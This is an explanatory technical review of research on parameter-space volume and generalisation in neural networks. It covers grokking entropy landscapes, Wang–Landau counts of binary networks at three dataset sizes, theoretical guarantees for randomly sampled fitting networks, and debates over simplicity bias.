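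There could be a bottleneck between memorising and generalising networks even though the landscape shows no dip. The landscape sorts networks only by loss and accuracy, and networks that match on both may lie in separate regions. Networks with intermediate accuracy in some other region could therefore fill in the dip that the bottleneck would otherwise produce.

As a control, Zhang, Shang and colleagues fixed the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 30, which largely prevents grokking. They rescaled the weights after every step and repeated the sampling for three network widths. Networks trained with AdamW now stayed close to the typical networks throughout, with only slightly lower test accuracy, and the sampling no longer found the severe memorising states. This supports the idea that grokking is a delay in reaching typical networks, and shows that much of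 the original gap depended on the range of weights allowed.

They then turned the sampling method into an optimiser, WanD, which keeps a running estimate of entropy as a function of training loss and pushes the network away from losses it has already visited, without using test data. On modular addition, WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did, but its test accuracy rose with almost no delay after its training accuracy, and it used no weight decay. The network's weight norm rose to about 175, so small weights are not necessary for generalisation, although Harwani suggests that the norm at which generalising solutions predominate may depend on the optimiser.

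An optimiser that seeks volume should drift towards large weights, because the transformer has about 215,000 parameters, and in that many dimensions a ball of radius 175 has roughly 10^165,000 times the volume of a ball of radius 30. WanD is still only a demonstration. It is sensitive to its settings and unstable near the end of training. A hybrid with AdamW learned x² + y nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone, but it used test accuracy to set the mix of the two methods, which a real training method cannot do.

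### How both results can hold

Local volume can fall while entropy rises. Suppose there are 10^20 memorising regions, each with a volume of 10^100, and 10^60 generalising regions, each with a volume of 10^80. When a network moves from a memorising region to a generalising one, the volume around it falls by a factor of 10^20. But the generalising regions have a total volume of 10^140, compared with 10^120 for the memorising regions. This is the many-small-minima argument again, except that the small, numerous minima are now the generalising ones.

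There can be more generalising regions even though only one way of filling in the table is right, because many parameter settings compute that table. In Gromov's solution, two phases in every hidden unit are free, so a network with 500 units has a 1,000-dimensional family of approximate solutions. The family is curved, because changing a phase moves the weights around a circle. A straight line from any solution soon leaves the family, so the estimate by Fan and colleagues would cover only a small part of the family's volume.

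The two studies also differ in that Fan and colleagues measured a network trained with AdamW, whereas Zhang, Shang and colleagues described the typical network with a given loss and accuracy. A trained network can generalise perfectly and still be untypical. It could lie in a narrow valley of the loss even if most networks that generalise lie in wide ones.

The amount of training data may be just as important. The exhaustive-learning formula implies that each new training pair divides the total volume of memorising networks, which answer unseen pairs at chance level, by about 97, but doesn't change the volume of perfectly generalising networks. Increasing the training set from 30% to 50% of the table modulo 97 would cut the volume of memorising networks by a factor of about 10^3,739. Memorising networks could hold nearly all the fitting volume in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, but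 a negligible share at the 50% that Zhang, Shang and colleagues used.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) likewise argues that, as training data are added, the set of parameter settings with zero loss shrinks towards the region that contains the correct algorithm. This would also explain why grokking needs a minimum amount of data. If perfectly generalising networks took up only 10^−5,000 of the parameter volume before training, they would take up more volume than the memorising ones once the training set reached about 2,500 pairs. Nobody has tested this explanation by sampling entropy at several training-set sizes. It could not be the whole explanation, because the minimum that Gromov found also depends on the optimiser, which does not affect the volumes.

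The choice of loss may matter too. Zhang, Shang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which, with bounded weights, favours networks that get large outputs from limited weights. One theory of grokking, by Varma and colleagues, holds that generalising networks do this better than memorising ones. If so, memorising networks would be scarce at the lowest losses partly because they cannot reach those losses with bounded weights. Squared error, which Gromov's set-up uses, gives each output a fixed target and does not reward exceeding it, so generalising networks may not have the same advantage there.

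The bounds are a matter of judgement. Zhang, Shang and colleagues set them separately for each layer, wide enough to include the weights that normal training reaches but not much wider. Fan and colleagues set no bounds and measured steps relative to the size of the weights. A fair test would train one architecture on one split of the table with one loss, and measure both quantities before and after the transition.

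### Networks that memorise noise afterwards

If typical generalising networks have more room around them, they should be harder to damage. In July 2026, Zhang, Chan and colleagues tested this with the transformer for addition modulo 67. They took one typical network from the entropy landscape and one trained with AdamW, both with a weight norm of 30 and a test accuracy of 100%. They then trained each network on its original data plus 500 new examples until it had memorised all of them. The new examples used separate symbols, so they did not contradict the original data.

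| New examples | Typical network, accuracy on the original test set | AdamW network, accuracy on the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | about 95% | about 75% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | above 98% | about 84% |
| x + y modulo 37 | about 100% | about 97% |

Both networks kept fitting the original training pairs perfectly, so they lost accuracy only on pairs they had generalised to. The typical network kept more of its accuracy, even though most of its weight matrices changed direction more than the other network's. One would expect this if it lay in a larger region, but Zhang, Chan and colleagues did not measure the local volume of either network.

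The comparison has two weaknesses. The noise experiments used ten random seeds but started from only one network of each type, so the difference could partly be specific to those two networks. The starting training losses also differed, at about 0.37 for the typical network and 0.14 for the AdamW network (natural logarithms of about −1 and −2). The typical network's loss on the original pairs therefore had further to fall, and the gradients from those pairs may have done more to preserve the old solution while the network learned the noise. Starting both networks at the same loss would remove this explanation.

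Effective rank measures how many independent directions a weight matrix makes substantial use of. In one of the attention matrices, it was 96.8 for the typical network and 2.2 for the AdamW network. It was also higher for the typical network in all the other attention matrices and the two main hidden-layer matrices. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that generalising networks are simple. Zhang, Chan and colleagues suggest that the extra directions provide redundancy. However, DeMoss and colleagues found that effective rank falls when regularised networks generalise and stays high in networks that only memorise.

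Networks that memorise and networks that generalise robustly can thus both have high rank. A likely reason is that random values in directions the task does not need raise the rank without affecting the answers, and that networks with these values take up far more volume than networks without them. Weight decay and the other regularisers DeMoss and colleagues used push networks towards low rank, while sampling by volume does not. Compressing the typical networks with DeMoss and colleagues' method would show whether they contain an equally simple solution underneath the random values.

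## Binary networks with 30, 300 and 600 training images

Experiments with random guessing and entropy landscapes led to opposite conclusions about the volume hypothesis. Using random guessing, Peleg and Hein found that typical networks that fit the training data did worse on test data than networks trained with SGD, while Yang and colleagues, using entropy landscapes, found that they did better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, since guessing is feasible only with very few images. They therefore measured the same networks with 30, 300 and 600 training images, in work published at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The volumes discussed here are total volumes and volume shares, not the sizes of individual minima.

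### Counting binary networks

Every weight in these networks is either +1 or −1. A network with N weights therefore has 2^N possible settings, and the volume of a set of networks is the number of settings in it. Unlike with continuous weights, one layer can't be scaled up and the next scaled down to compensate, the parameter space needs no imposed bounds, and the volume doesn't depend on a unit of length.

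The total volume g(A, Q) is now the number of settings that classify A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q, and these numbers add up to 2^N. If D is the number of training images, g(D, Q) counts the networks that fit all of them. This count falls so steeply on either side of its peak that a randomly chosen fitting network almost always has a test accuracy close to the peak. The accuracy at the peak is therefore roughly the test accuracy that Guess and Check would reach if it were feasible to run.

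Pakman and colleagues used three architectures. The base network has one convolutional layer with six filters, a hidden layer of 64 units and an output layer. Its 75,958 binary weights have about 10^22,866 possible settings. The deeper network has a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights. The wider one has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. Each architecture learned to classify images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, using training sets with equal numbers of images per class.

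### What replica exchange adds

The basic Wang–Landau walk estimates g by steering away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. A single walk can take extremely long to cover a wide range of accuracies. One can instead split the range into windows and run a separate walk in each, but a walk may then miss a large part of the volume in its window. For example, suppose two groups of networks both have test accuracies near 65%, and every path of small changes between them passes through networks with 60%. A walk confined to accuracies between 62% and 66% cannot cross from one group to the other.

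Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, solved this by letting the windows overlap and letting neighbouring walks exchange their current settings, called replicas. If walk i holds network X and walk j holds network Y, and both networks lie in the overlap, they swap with probability

min(1, g_i(X) g_j(Y) / (g_i(Y) g_j(X)))

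where g_i(X) is walk i's current estimate of g at the accuracies of X. Each estimate is correct only up to an unknown constant factor, but the constants cancel in this fraction. Once both estimates have the right shape, the fraction equals 1 and the walks always swap. A network that is stuck in one window can then move into the next, change there and come back by another route. In a simplified model of a protein on a surface, Vogel and colleagues found that single walks failed to converge within a year of computing time, while all the runs with replica exchange finished within a month.

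Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once, each on its own GPU and in its own window of test accuracy. For the base network and 300 MNIST images, for example, four windows covered test accuracies from 62.0% to 71.9%, and each shared about half its range with the next. They then shifted the four curves of log g up or down until the curves agreed as well as possible in the overlaps, and averaged them there.

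A typical step proposed flipping between three and nine weights, and the walks accepted about 40% of these proposals. Each proposal required reclassifying all 10,000 test images. Each walk took about 1.5 million steps an hour. The run for the wider network with 600 MNIST images lasted 645 hours, or almost 27 days, with 969 million steps per walk.

To keep the computation feasible, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy within about ten percentage points of the peak, which they had located in trial runs. Networks as good as the trained ones usually lie outside this range, so the counts don't measure how rare they are. Replica exchange also can't help a walk cross these outer limits. Five errors are 17% of a training set of 30 images but less than 1% of one with 600, so with more data there is a greater risk that some fitting networks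 are cut off from the others. They compared four independent runs of the method for one case, the deeper network with 30 MNIST images, where the limit on training errors is loosest.

### The results at three dataset sizes

For comparison, the same binary networks were trained with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous copy of every weight, uses only the signs of these copies to compute outputs and gradients, and applies the updates to the copies. Training used either full-batch gradient descent, which uses all training images at every step, or SGD with batches of 5, 30 and 60 images for the datasets of 30, 300 and 600 images respectively. Both used the Adam update rule.

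On MNIST, the typical version of the base network that fit the training data classified 28.5% of test images correctly with 30 training images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. When trained with full-batch gradient descent, the network classified 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5% correctly. The table gives the typical accuracy for all the networks and how much more accurate the trained ones were.

| Network | Typical accuracy (%) with 30, 300, 600 images | Lead of gradient descent (points) | Lead of SGD (points) |
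|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

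Typical networks that fit the training data improved with more data in every case. The trained networks' lead over them shrank sharply between 30 and 300 images. Averaged over the six cases, gradient descent's lead fell from about 27 points to 14, and SGD's from 23 to 10.

The change from 300 to 600 images was much smaller and less regular. The average leads fell to 11 and 8 points, but SGD's lead grew in three of the six cases, and gradient descent's grew in one. SGD's three increases may be noise, because they were about one point or less and repeated training runs varied by several points. The same variation makes some of the decreases uncertain. The full paper states that the advantage of gradient learning "generally diminishes" as data are added. The abstract on the conference website leaves out "generally", which makes the claim too strong for the step from 300 to 600 images.

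On Fashion-MNIST, the gap between gradient descent and typical networks narrowed partly because gradient descent did not improve when the training set grew from 300 to 600 images. Its score went from 76.5% to 76.4% with the base network and from 72.8% to 71.0% with the deeper one. Doubling the data usually helps, and the results at 600 images varied by four or five points between runs, so some runs may have trained badly. If so, better training would have left a wider gap.

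Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more training data also depends on how it is measured. As two accuracies both approach 100%, the gap between them in percentage points must shrink, even if the ratio of their test errors does not. With 30 MNIST images, the typical base network made 1.73 times as many test errors as the one trained with gradient descent. This ratio rose to 1.99 with 300 images and 2.17 with 600. It was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three MNIST networks, but lower for all three Fashion-MNIST networks, falling from 1.66 to 1.39 for the base network. The evidence that the advantage shrinks is stronger for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST, and part of it may come from the training runs that failed to improve.

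### Sharper density curves

Pakman and colleagues also found that log g(D, Q) curves more sharply around its peak as data are added, for every architecture and both image collections. Test accuracy varies considerably among networks that fit 30 training images, but falls within a narrow band for nearly all networks that fit 600. Pakman and colleagues write that this is consistent with the idea that the volume of networks that generalise well shrinks as the dataset grows, and with the shrinking low-loss regions that Fan and colleagues measured.

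But the shape of the curve doesn't show that the volume shrinks. A set of networks can become more uniform in accuracy whether it gets smaller, stays the same size or grows. The method gives log g only up to an added constant, which differs for each training set, and the curves are shifted so that their peaks line up before they are compared. Mele and colleagues could determine this constant for their binary networks because their walks covered every possible training error and the counts had to add up to 2^N. Pakman and colleagues covered only the top six training accuracies, so they can't determine it this way.

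The comparison with Fan and colleagues also mixes the local volume around one trained network with the distribution of test accuracies across all networks that fit the training data, and either could change without the other.

A simpler explanation follows from the exhaustive-learning formula, under which each training image multiplies the number of networks with accuracy Q by Q. After n images, the logarithm of the number is

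log V_n(Q) = log V_0(Q) + n log Q

where V_0(Q) is the number of networks with accuracy Q before training. At the peak Q*, the slope of this curve is zero. Asking how the peak moves when n increases gives

curvature at the peak = 1 / (Q* × dQ*/dn)

where dQ*/dn is the gain in typical accuracy per extra image. The curve therefore becomes sharper when each extra image improves typical accuracy by less, unless Q* has risen enough to cancel the effect. The typical base network on MNIST gained 0.14 percentage points per image between 30 and 300 images, and only 0.03 between 300 and 600. Putting these averages into the formula gives a typical spread in accuracy of about 2.6 points in the first range and 1.4 in the second. The gain per image fell at least fivefold in all six cases, far more than Q* rose, so the formula predicts sharpening in all six, without any reference to the shape or size of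 individual minima.

The total number of networks with zero training error shrinks as images are added, because extra images can only rule networks out. Mele and colleagues note that in the simplest binary network, with random inputs and labels, the logarithm of the number of weight settings with zero error falls to zero as the number of examples rises to a critical value.

The typical test accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much the volume falls on MNIST. Each further image removes, on average, the fraction of fitting networks that misclassify it. For the base network, between 67% and 75% of the fitting networks should also fit each new image from the 301st to the 600th, which reduces their number by a factor between 10^37 and 10^53 over the 300 images. The same calculation from 30 to 300 images gives a factor between 10^47 and 10^148. Even if the first 30 images were as hard to fit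 as random labels, more than 10^22,600 of the original 10^22,866 settings should still fit all 600 images. These estimates rely on averages over many training sets, but they show that the volume can fall by many orders of magnitude while typical test accuracy rises from 28.5% to 75.0%.

The volume hypothesis concerns the relative volumes of good and bad networks, and in these experiments the better networks' share of the volume grew as data were added. Fan and colleagues point out that the hypothesis makes no prediction about how absolute volumes change with dataset size, so the fall in volume by itself doesn't count for or against it.

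### Does dataset size explain the opposite verdicts?

Pakman and colleagues propose that the amount of training data explains why earlier studies disagreed about SGD's advantage. They argue that with little data, SGD finds atypical networks that generalise much better than the average network that fits the training data. With more data, the typical network approaches the same performance. On this account, Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD because they mostly used 32 or fewer training images, and Yang and colleagues found none because they used large datasets.

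Dataset size alone cannot explain why typical networks generalise better than SGD in some studies and worse in others. Pakman and colleagues found typical networks between 6.5 and 14.9 percentage points behind SGD with 300 MNIST images, but Yang and colleagues found them ahead with only 250. Zhang's earlier study also found them ahead on the spirals task, with 40 training examples.

Peleg and Hein also tested a larger training set, in a supplementary experiment with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7. They again found that widening the network improved SGD's results but didn't change those of guessing. This set had 64 images per class, slightly more than the 60 per class in the largest training sets of Pakman and colleagues. Two classes are easier to separate than ten, so the number of images is an imperfect measure of how much the data constrain a network.

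| | Peleg and Hein | Yang and colleagues, MNIST | Pakman and colleagues, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 16 | 250 | 300 |
| Weights | Continuous | Continuous, within a box | +1 or −1 |
| Number of parameters | Up to 43,746 | 362 | 75,958 to 151,862 |
| Condition for comparison | No training errors | Equal, low training loss | No training errors |
| Typical network compared with SGD | 13.5 points behind | About 8 points ahead | 6.5 to 14.9 points behind |

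In the last two columns, the typical network is 8 points ahead of the SGD network for the small network of Yang and colleagues, but 11.7 points behind it for the base network here. An explanation of this difference of almost 20 points must account for two changes, each contributing about half. The typical network of Yang and colleagues is better, at 76% instead of 66.6%, and their SGD network is worse, at 68% instead of 78.3%.

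### Other candidates

The size of the network could account for much of the poor SGD result. A network with 362 parameters trained on 250 images has fewer than two parameters per image, while the base network trained on 300 images has about 250 binary weights per image. Gradient descent has fewer ways to reach a good fit in a small network. Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of typical networks faded as width increased. The binary networks show a similar pattern at 300 and 600 images, where SGD's lead over the typical network was larger with 128 hidden units than with 64 on both image collections. For full-batch gradient descent, the effect of width was mixed.

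The effect of size on typical networks is less clear, so we can't assume that a small network has better typical solutions. Pakman and colleagues found that widening the binary network raised typical accuracy in five of six cases and barely changed it in the other. Peleg and Hein found hardly any effect, and Zhang's networks with perfect accuracy on the spirals got worse with extra neurons. Alexander and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that guessing gets worse with width. Adding a layer to the binary network raised typical accuracy in three cases and lowered it in three. Pakman and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to the particular networks and datasets.

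The comparison also depends on the training method. Yang and colleagues tuned SGD for continuous weights, while Pakman and colleagues used Adam with BinaryConnect and one learning rate throughout. On MNIST with 300 images, switching the base network from small batches to the full batch raised its average test accuracy from 78.3% to 83.2% and reduced the variation between runs from 8.0 points to 0.8. The choice of batch size can therefore change the measured gap by about five points. This does not reverse the result, because typical networks trailed both methods at every dataset size. If BinaryConnect is a poor way to train binary networks, a better method would put typical networks even further behind.

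Binary weights might make the networks that training finds especially untypical. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) analyses single-layer networks with binary and with continuous weights. In the binary case, most solutions lie in a huge number of small, isolated clusters that training algorithms cannot reach. A small fraction lie in wide, flat regions and perform much better on test data, so training that finds these regions will beat the typical solution. Large local volume therefore goes with good generalisation in this case, even though total volume favours worse networks.

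Rare wide regions also exist in the continuous version, although most of the other solutions there form clusters of many sizes. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect typical networks to outperform SGD once weights are continuous. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, typical networks with continuous weights still did much worse than SGD, so the gap does not depend on binary weights, though they may widen it.

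Of the differences between the studies, the condition for counting a network best matches their results. Both studies in which typical networks did worse than SGD counted every network with zero training errors, while the study in which they did better compared networks at the same low loss. A network with zero training errors can score the right class only slightly above the others, whereas a low loss with bounded weights requires a clear margin. That could explain why Yang and colleagues' typical MNIST network did better than the binary ones despite having fewer training images.

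SGD usually keeps lowering the loss after reaching zero training error, so its advantage in generalisation over typical zero-error networks may come from the lower loss or from a separate bias towards networks that generalise. Peleg and Hein found that SGD also generalised better at similar losses, but only at fairly high ones.

Pakman and colleagues could separate these explanations by sorting the binary networks by training loss as well as by errors, then comparing the typical network at SGD's final loss with SGD. If typical networks then did better than SGD at 300 images, the condition for fitting would explain much of the disagreement. If they still did worse, network size and the type of weights would be more likely causes. Repeating the count with a few hundred binary weights, close to the size of Yang and colleagues' MNIST network, would test the effect of size directly and take far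 less computation.

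## Why simple functions may hold more volume: the proofs

Among the binary networks, the better ones' share of the volume grew as training data were added, but counting networks doesn't explain why good ones have much volume to begin with. The leading answer is that if a function is simple enough for a small network to compute, a vast number of parameter settings of a large network also compute it. Several theorems use this idea to give guarantees for Guess and Check. They concern total volumes and volume shares, not the sizes of individual minima.

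### Free weights

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, illustrate the idea with strings of bits. Suppose that each string of 1,000 bits describes a function, that only the part up to the first end marker counts, and that all strings are equally likely. If a function needs just 20 bits, including the marker, the other 980 can take any value. A random string then describes this function with a probability of at least one in 2^20, or about one in a million, whereas a function that needs all 1,000 bits has a probability of one in 2^1,000. Short descriptions have this advantage because each one begins many different strings. If each description appeared only once, with nothing after the marker, short descriptions would be no more likely than long ones.

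Spare units in a neural network have the same effect as the free bits. Take a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, in which every weight has one of four values, including zero. Suppose a small network with five hidden units gives the correct label for every input. The large network computes the same function if five of its units copy the small network's weights and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 1,500 of its 101,000 weights. The remaining 99,500 lead into the 995 unused units and can take any value, so at least 4^99,500 settings of the weights, or about 10^59,905, give this function. A function that needs all 1,000 units may have little more than the 10^2,568 settings that come from reordering them.

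### A guarantee for discrete weights

Let v be the fraction of parameter settings that compute the target function exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that Guess and Check returns a network with a test error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples n exceeds

(ln(1/v) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

The proof works because Guess and Check needs at most about 1/v draws, however large the training set. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/v networks that it could have drawn before seeing any data. A network with a test error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Once n is large enough to make this probability much smaller than v, the list probably contains no network that fits the examples but has a test error above ε.

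In the example with 1,000 hidden units, v is at least 4^(−1,500), so ln(1/v) is at most 2,079. About 20,900 examples are enough for a test error below 10% with 95% confidence. A standard bound that counts every setting of the large network would require 1.4 million examples. Once n is large enough, the share of the fitting volume held by networks with high test error also falls exponentially. With 30,000 examples, networks with a test error of 10% or more hold less than about 10^−66 of that volume, except on a similarly small fraction of training sets.

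In deeper networks, silencing a unit takes a zero on each of its connections to the copied units, which makes copies rarer. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving every unit its own scale factor, as some common architectures do, reduces this cost because a single zero silences the whole unit. If the small and large networks have a_l and b_l units in layer l, and each weight has q possible values, then

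ln(1/v) ≤ Σ (a_l a_(l−1) + 2b_l) ln q

where the sum runs over the layers. The cost of a larger network thus grows only in proportion to its width, although its number of weights grows with the square.

These guarantees require a small network that labels everything correctly, and nobody knows how small such a network can be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate how small it would have to be for their bound to match the error of ResNet18, a standard classifier that mislabels about 30% of ImageNet images. They arrive at a version of ResNet18 with an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. They cannot check whether a network this small can label everything correctly, because training may fail to find the right parameters even if they exist. The estimate also applies a bound for two classes to ImageNet, which has a thousand.

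### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, exact copies have no volume, because copying a weight confines it to a single value. Buzaglo and colleagues have a version for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, but it assumes the data stay a certain angle away from the small network's boundaries. In October 2026, Madhow and Wang proved a result for networks of any depth.

They consider fully connected rectifier networks with W units per layer and D layers, whose weights can take any value between −M and M, with M at least 1. The network has to predict numbers, and it fits the data if each of its training outputs is within a tolerance τ of the label. Its error is the probability of missing by more than τ on a new input. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

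- The inputs are independent draws from one distribution and lie within fixed bounds.
- The labels are the exact values of some function f.
- A smaller network, with w units per layer, d layers and weights in the same range, matches f to within τ/2 on every possible input. Madhow and Wang call it a witness.
- W is greater than w, and D is at least d.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network drawn uniformly from those that fit has an error below

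(C w W D ln q + ln(1/δ)) / n

where C depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, and ln q is at most d + 2 times a logarithm of the other quantities. Without constants and logarithms, the error is of order wdWD/n. Madhow and Wang derive similar rates for classification.

For a witness with w = 10 and d = 3 inside a network with W = 100 and D = 10, the leading term wdWD is 30,000, so the rate is 0.5 for 60,000 examples and 0.05 for 600,000. These figures leave out the constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal. Doubling W to 200 would double the rate, although it would roughly quadruple the number of weights. The theorem applies to every possible witness, so the smallest one sets the rate, even if nobody knows what it is.

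The proof compares a lower limit on the volume of all fitting networks with an upper limit on the volume of the bad ones:

1. Extend the witness to D layers by adding layers that pass values on unchanged.
2. Choose w units in each layer of the large network to copy the witness. Let each copied weight vary over a short interval next to its original value.
3. Silence the other units by giving them strongly negative biases and only tiny weights from the copied units. Their total input is then negative, so the rectifier outputs zero.
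4. Let all weights leading out of the silent units take any value from −M to M, since they multiply zero.

The resulting set of networks, which Madhow and Wang call deep lifts, has positive volume. Every network in it stays within τ/2 of the witness and therefore fits the data. The intervals in step 2 must be short enough to guarantee this closeness. In a general network, the effect of small weight changes can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with d, which is the source of the factor d in the rate. A deep but stable witness gives a better rate.

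For the upper limit, any fixed network with an error above t fits n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so the bad networks that fit occupy on average at most that fraction of the parameter space. Dividing one limit by the other gives

share of bad networks ≤ q^R e^(−tn)

on average over training sets, where R is the number of weights that the deep lifts restrict. The free weights cancel because they contribute equally to both volumes. With ten inputs and one output, the network in the example has 92,100 weights. Of these, 81,090 are free, 1,110 copy the witness and 9,900 keep the spare units silent, so R is 11,010.

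For networks with these counts, the leading term can be much smaller than the full bound. If the inputs and weights lie between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, ln q can be as large as 61, and R ln q is then about 670,000. The bound on the error therefore stays above 1, and guarantees nothing, until there are more than 670,000 examples. With that many examples, the leading term is only 0.045. The theorem explains how the volume of good networks can come to dominate, but it does not predict the accuracy of networks of this size on realistic datasets.

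### Fitting some false labels

The witness no longer fits if some labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang allow an adversary to look at the inputs and then change up to m labels by a limited amount. To restore a fit, they attach a second small network that corrects the witness's output at the m altered points. For each of these points, four rectifier units make a narrow bump along the first input coordinate. The bump equals the required correction at that point and is zero at all other training inputs. The bumps can share layers, so the extra width is about 4m/D units.

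The combined network fits every label, true or false, and is the new witness. Bad networks still have to match the n − m correct labels by chance. The error of a random fitting network, measured against the true function, is now of order W(wD + m)d/n. The proof also requires that the first coordinate not be too concentrated, so that the bumps can separate the points, and that the permitted range of weights grow with the dataset. A typical fitting network need not contain the bumps, which are used only in the proof.

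This agrees with the earlier findings that false labels reduce the volume of networks that fit the data, but the guarantee is useful only when few labels are false. In the example network, the term for false labels, Wmd/n, is below 1 only if fewer than one label in 300 is false, even ignoring constants and logarithms. If a fixed fraction of the labels is false, adding data does not bring the guaranteed error to zero.

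### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues prove that wider networks do worse in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of neural networks. An upper limit that rises with width is not enough to prove this. The task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix from some weighted sums of its entries. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The learner represents its answer as a product of weight matrices, possibly with an activation function between them. The depth is the number of weight matrices, and the width is the size of the dimensions between them. The test uses weighted sums orthogonal to those in training, so the training data alone provide no information about their values. To do well, the learner must favour low-rank matrices.

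The theorem on width covers activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or no activation, and priors that scale the weights to the width in the usual way. For fixed thresholds on the training loss and the test loss, as the width tends to infinity, the probability that Guess and Check meets the test threshold approaches that of a single random draw made without looking at the training data. For Gaussian priors, the difference between the two probabilities is at most of order 1/√k for width k. The probabilities converge because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the training sums gives no information about sums orthogonal to them.

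Gradient descent avoids this problem in at least one case. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for two weight matrices with no activation between them. If the training sums roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, gradient descent starting from small random weights reaches a low test loss with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Together, the two theorems give the first proven case in which Guess and Check does worse than gradient descent.

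Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that if Guess and Check has a training loss below a threshold, its test loss is below a constant multiple of that threshold, except with a probability of order 1/depth. The proof assumes that the hidden matrix has rank one and norm one, that there is no activation function, and that the prior rescales the weights so that their product also has norm one. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so the prior already favours matrices like the hidden one, and the training sums determine which of them it is. The result depends on this match and doesn't cover hidden matrices of higher rank, to which a very deep prior would be less suited.

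In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 training sums, Guess and Check fell to chance level as width increased and improved as depth increased up to ten. The same trends appeared with leaky rectifiers, which the theorems do not cover. The width theorem fixes the training threshold before the width grows, so a stricter threshold might still produce good generalisation at any particular width.

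The width theorem doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang, because it keeps the amount of data fixed as the width grows, while their bound is informative only if n is much larger than wdWD. The silencing step in their proof also relies on rectifiers and biases, which these matrix products don't have.

### Does volume explain anything?

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) objects that appealing to the larger basins of good solutions doesn't explain why basins differ so much in volume. Pakman and colleagues go further and call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. They call it tautological because saying that most networks that fit the training data generalise only restates that a randomly chosen one probably will. They call it ill-defined because it depends on the test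 data, whereas one can define simplicity bias, the tendency of random parameters to produce simple functions, without a test set.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this bias in a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to ten billion parameter settings at random and counted how often each function appeared. The frequent functions all had low complexity, measured by how far a standard compression method could shorten their list of 128 outputs. A simple curve fitted to the frequencies suggests that function probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though the sample can show only about ten of these directly.

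A correlation like this does not prove that simplicity bias causes generalisation, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the bias on purpose in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*. They used ten-layer tanh networks, in which random functions become more complicated as the spread of the starting weights increases. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the rest. Networks with a spread of 8 did much worse than those with a spread of 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

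Even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions still held most of the volume in total, although each had very little. At a spread of 1, the lower probability of complex functions nearly cancelled their greater number. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes the cancellation as exact, but the distribution in the preprint is only nearly flat.

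Peleg and Hein found that large starting weights can also handicap SGD directly, so the spread may have affected more than the volumes. As a check, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior share of each level of complexity by the chance of fitting the training set, much as in exhaustive learning. For both spreads, this reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found.

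Where Guess and Check is concerned, the charge of circularity is fair, because its success and the volume hypothesis are the same statement by definition. The claim that volume explains SGD is not circular, since SGD could favour networks for other reasons, and in several experiments it does. The best reply, however, is that one can measure a relevant volume without any test data. Let V be the probability that random parameters fit all n training examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a standard theorem to bound the expected test error e of a randomly drawn fitting network. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets,

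−ln(1 − e) ≤ (ln(1/V) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

They used a Gaussian process to estimate V for 10,000 images from each of three collections, with the ten classes merged into two. They compared the bound with the test error of trained networks.

| Images | Convolutional network: error, bound | Fully connected network: error, bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3%, 13.4% | 3.1%, 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1%, 17.5% | 7.0%, 18.8% |
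| CIFAR-10 | 32.0%, 48.5% | 34.1%, 51.8% |

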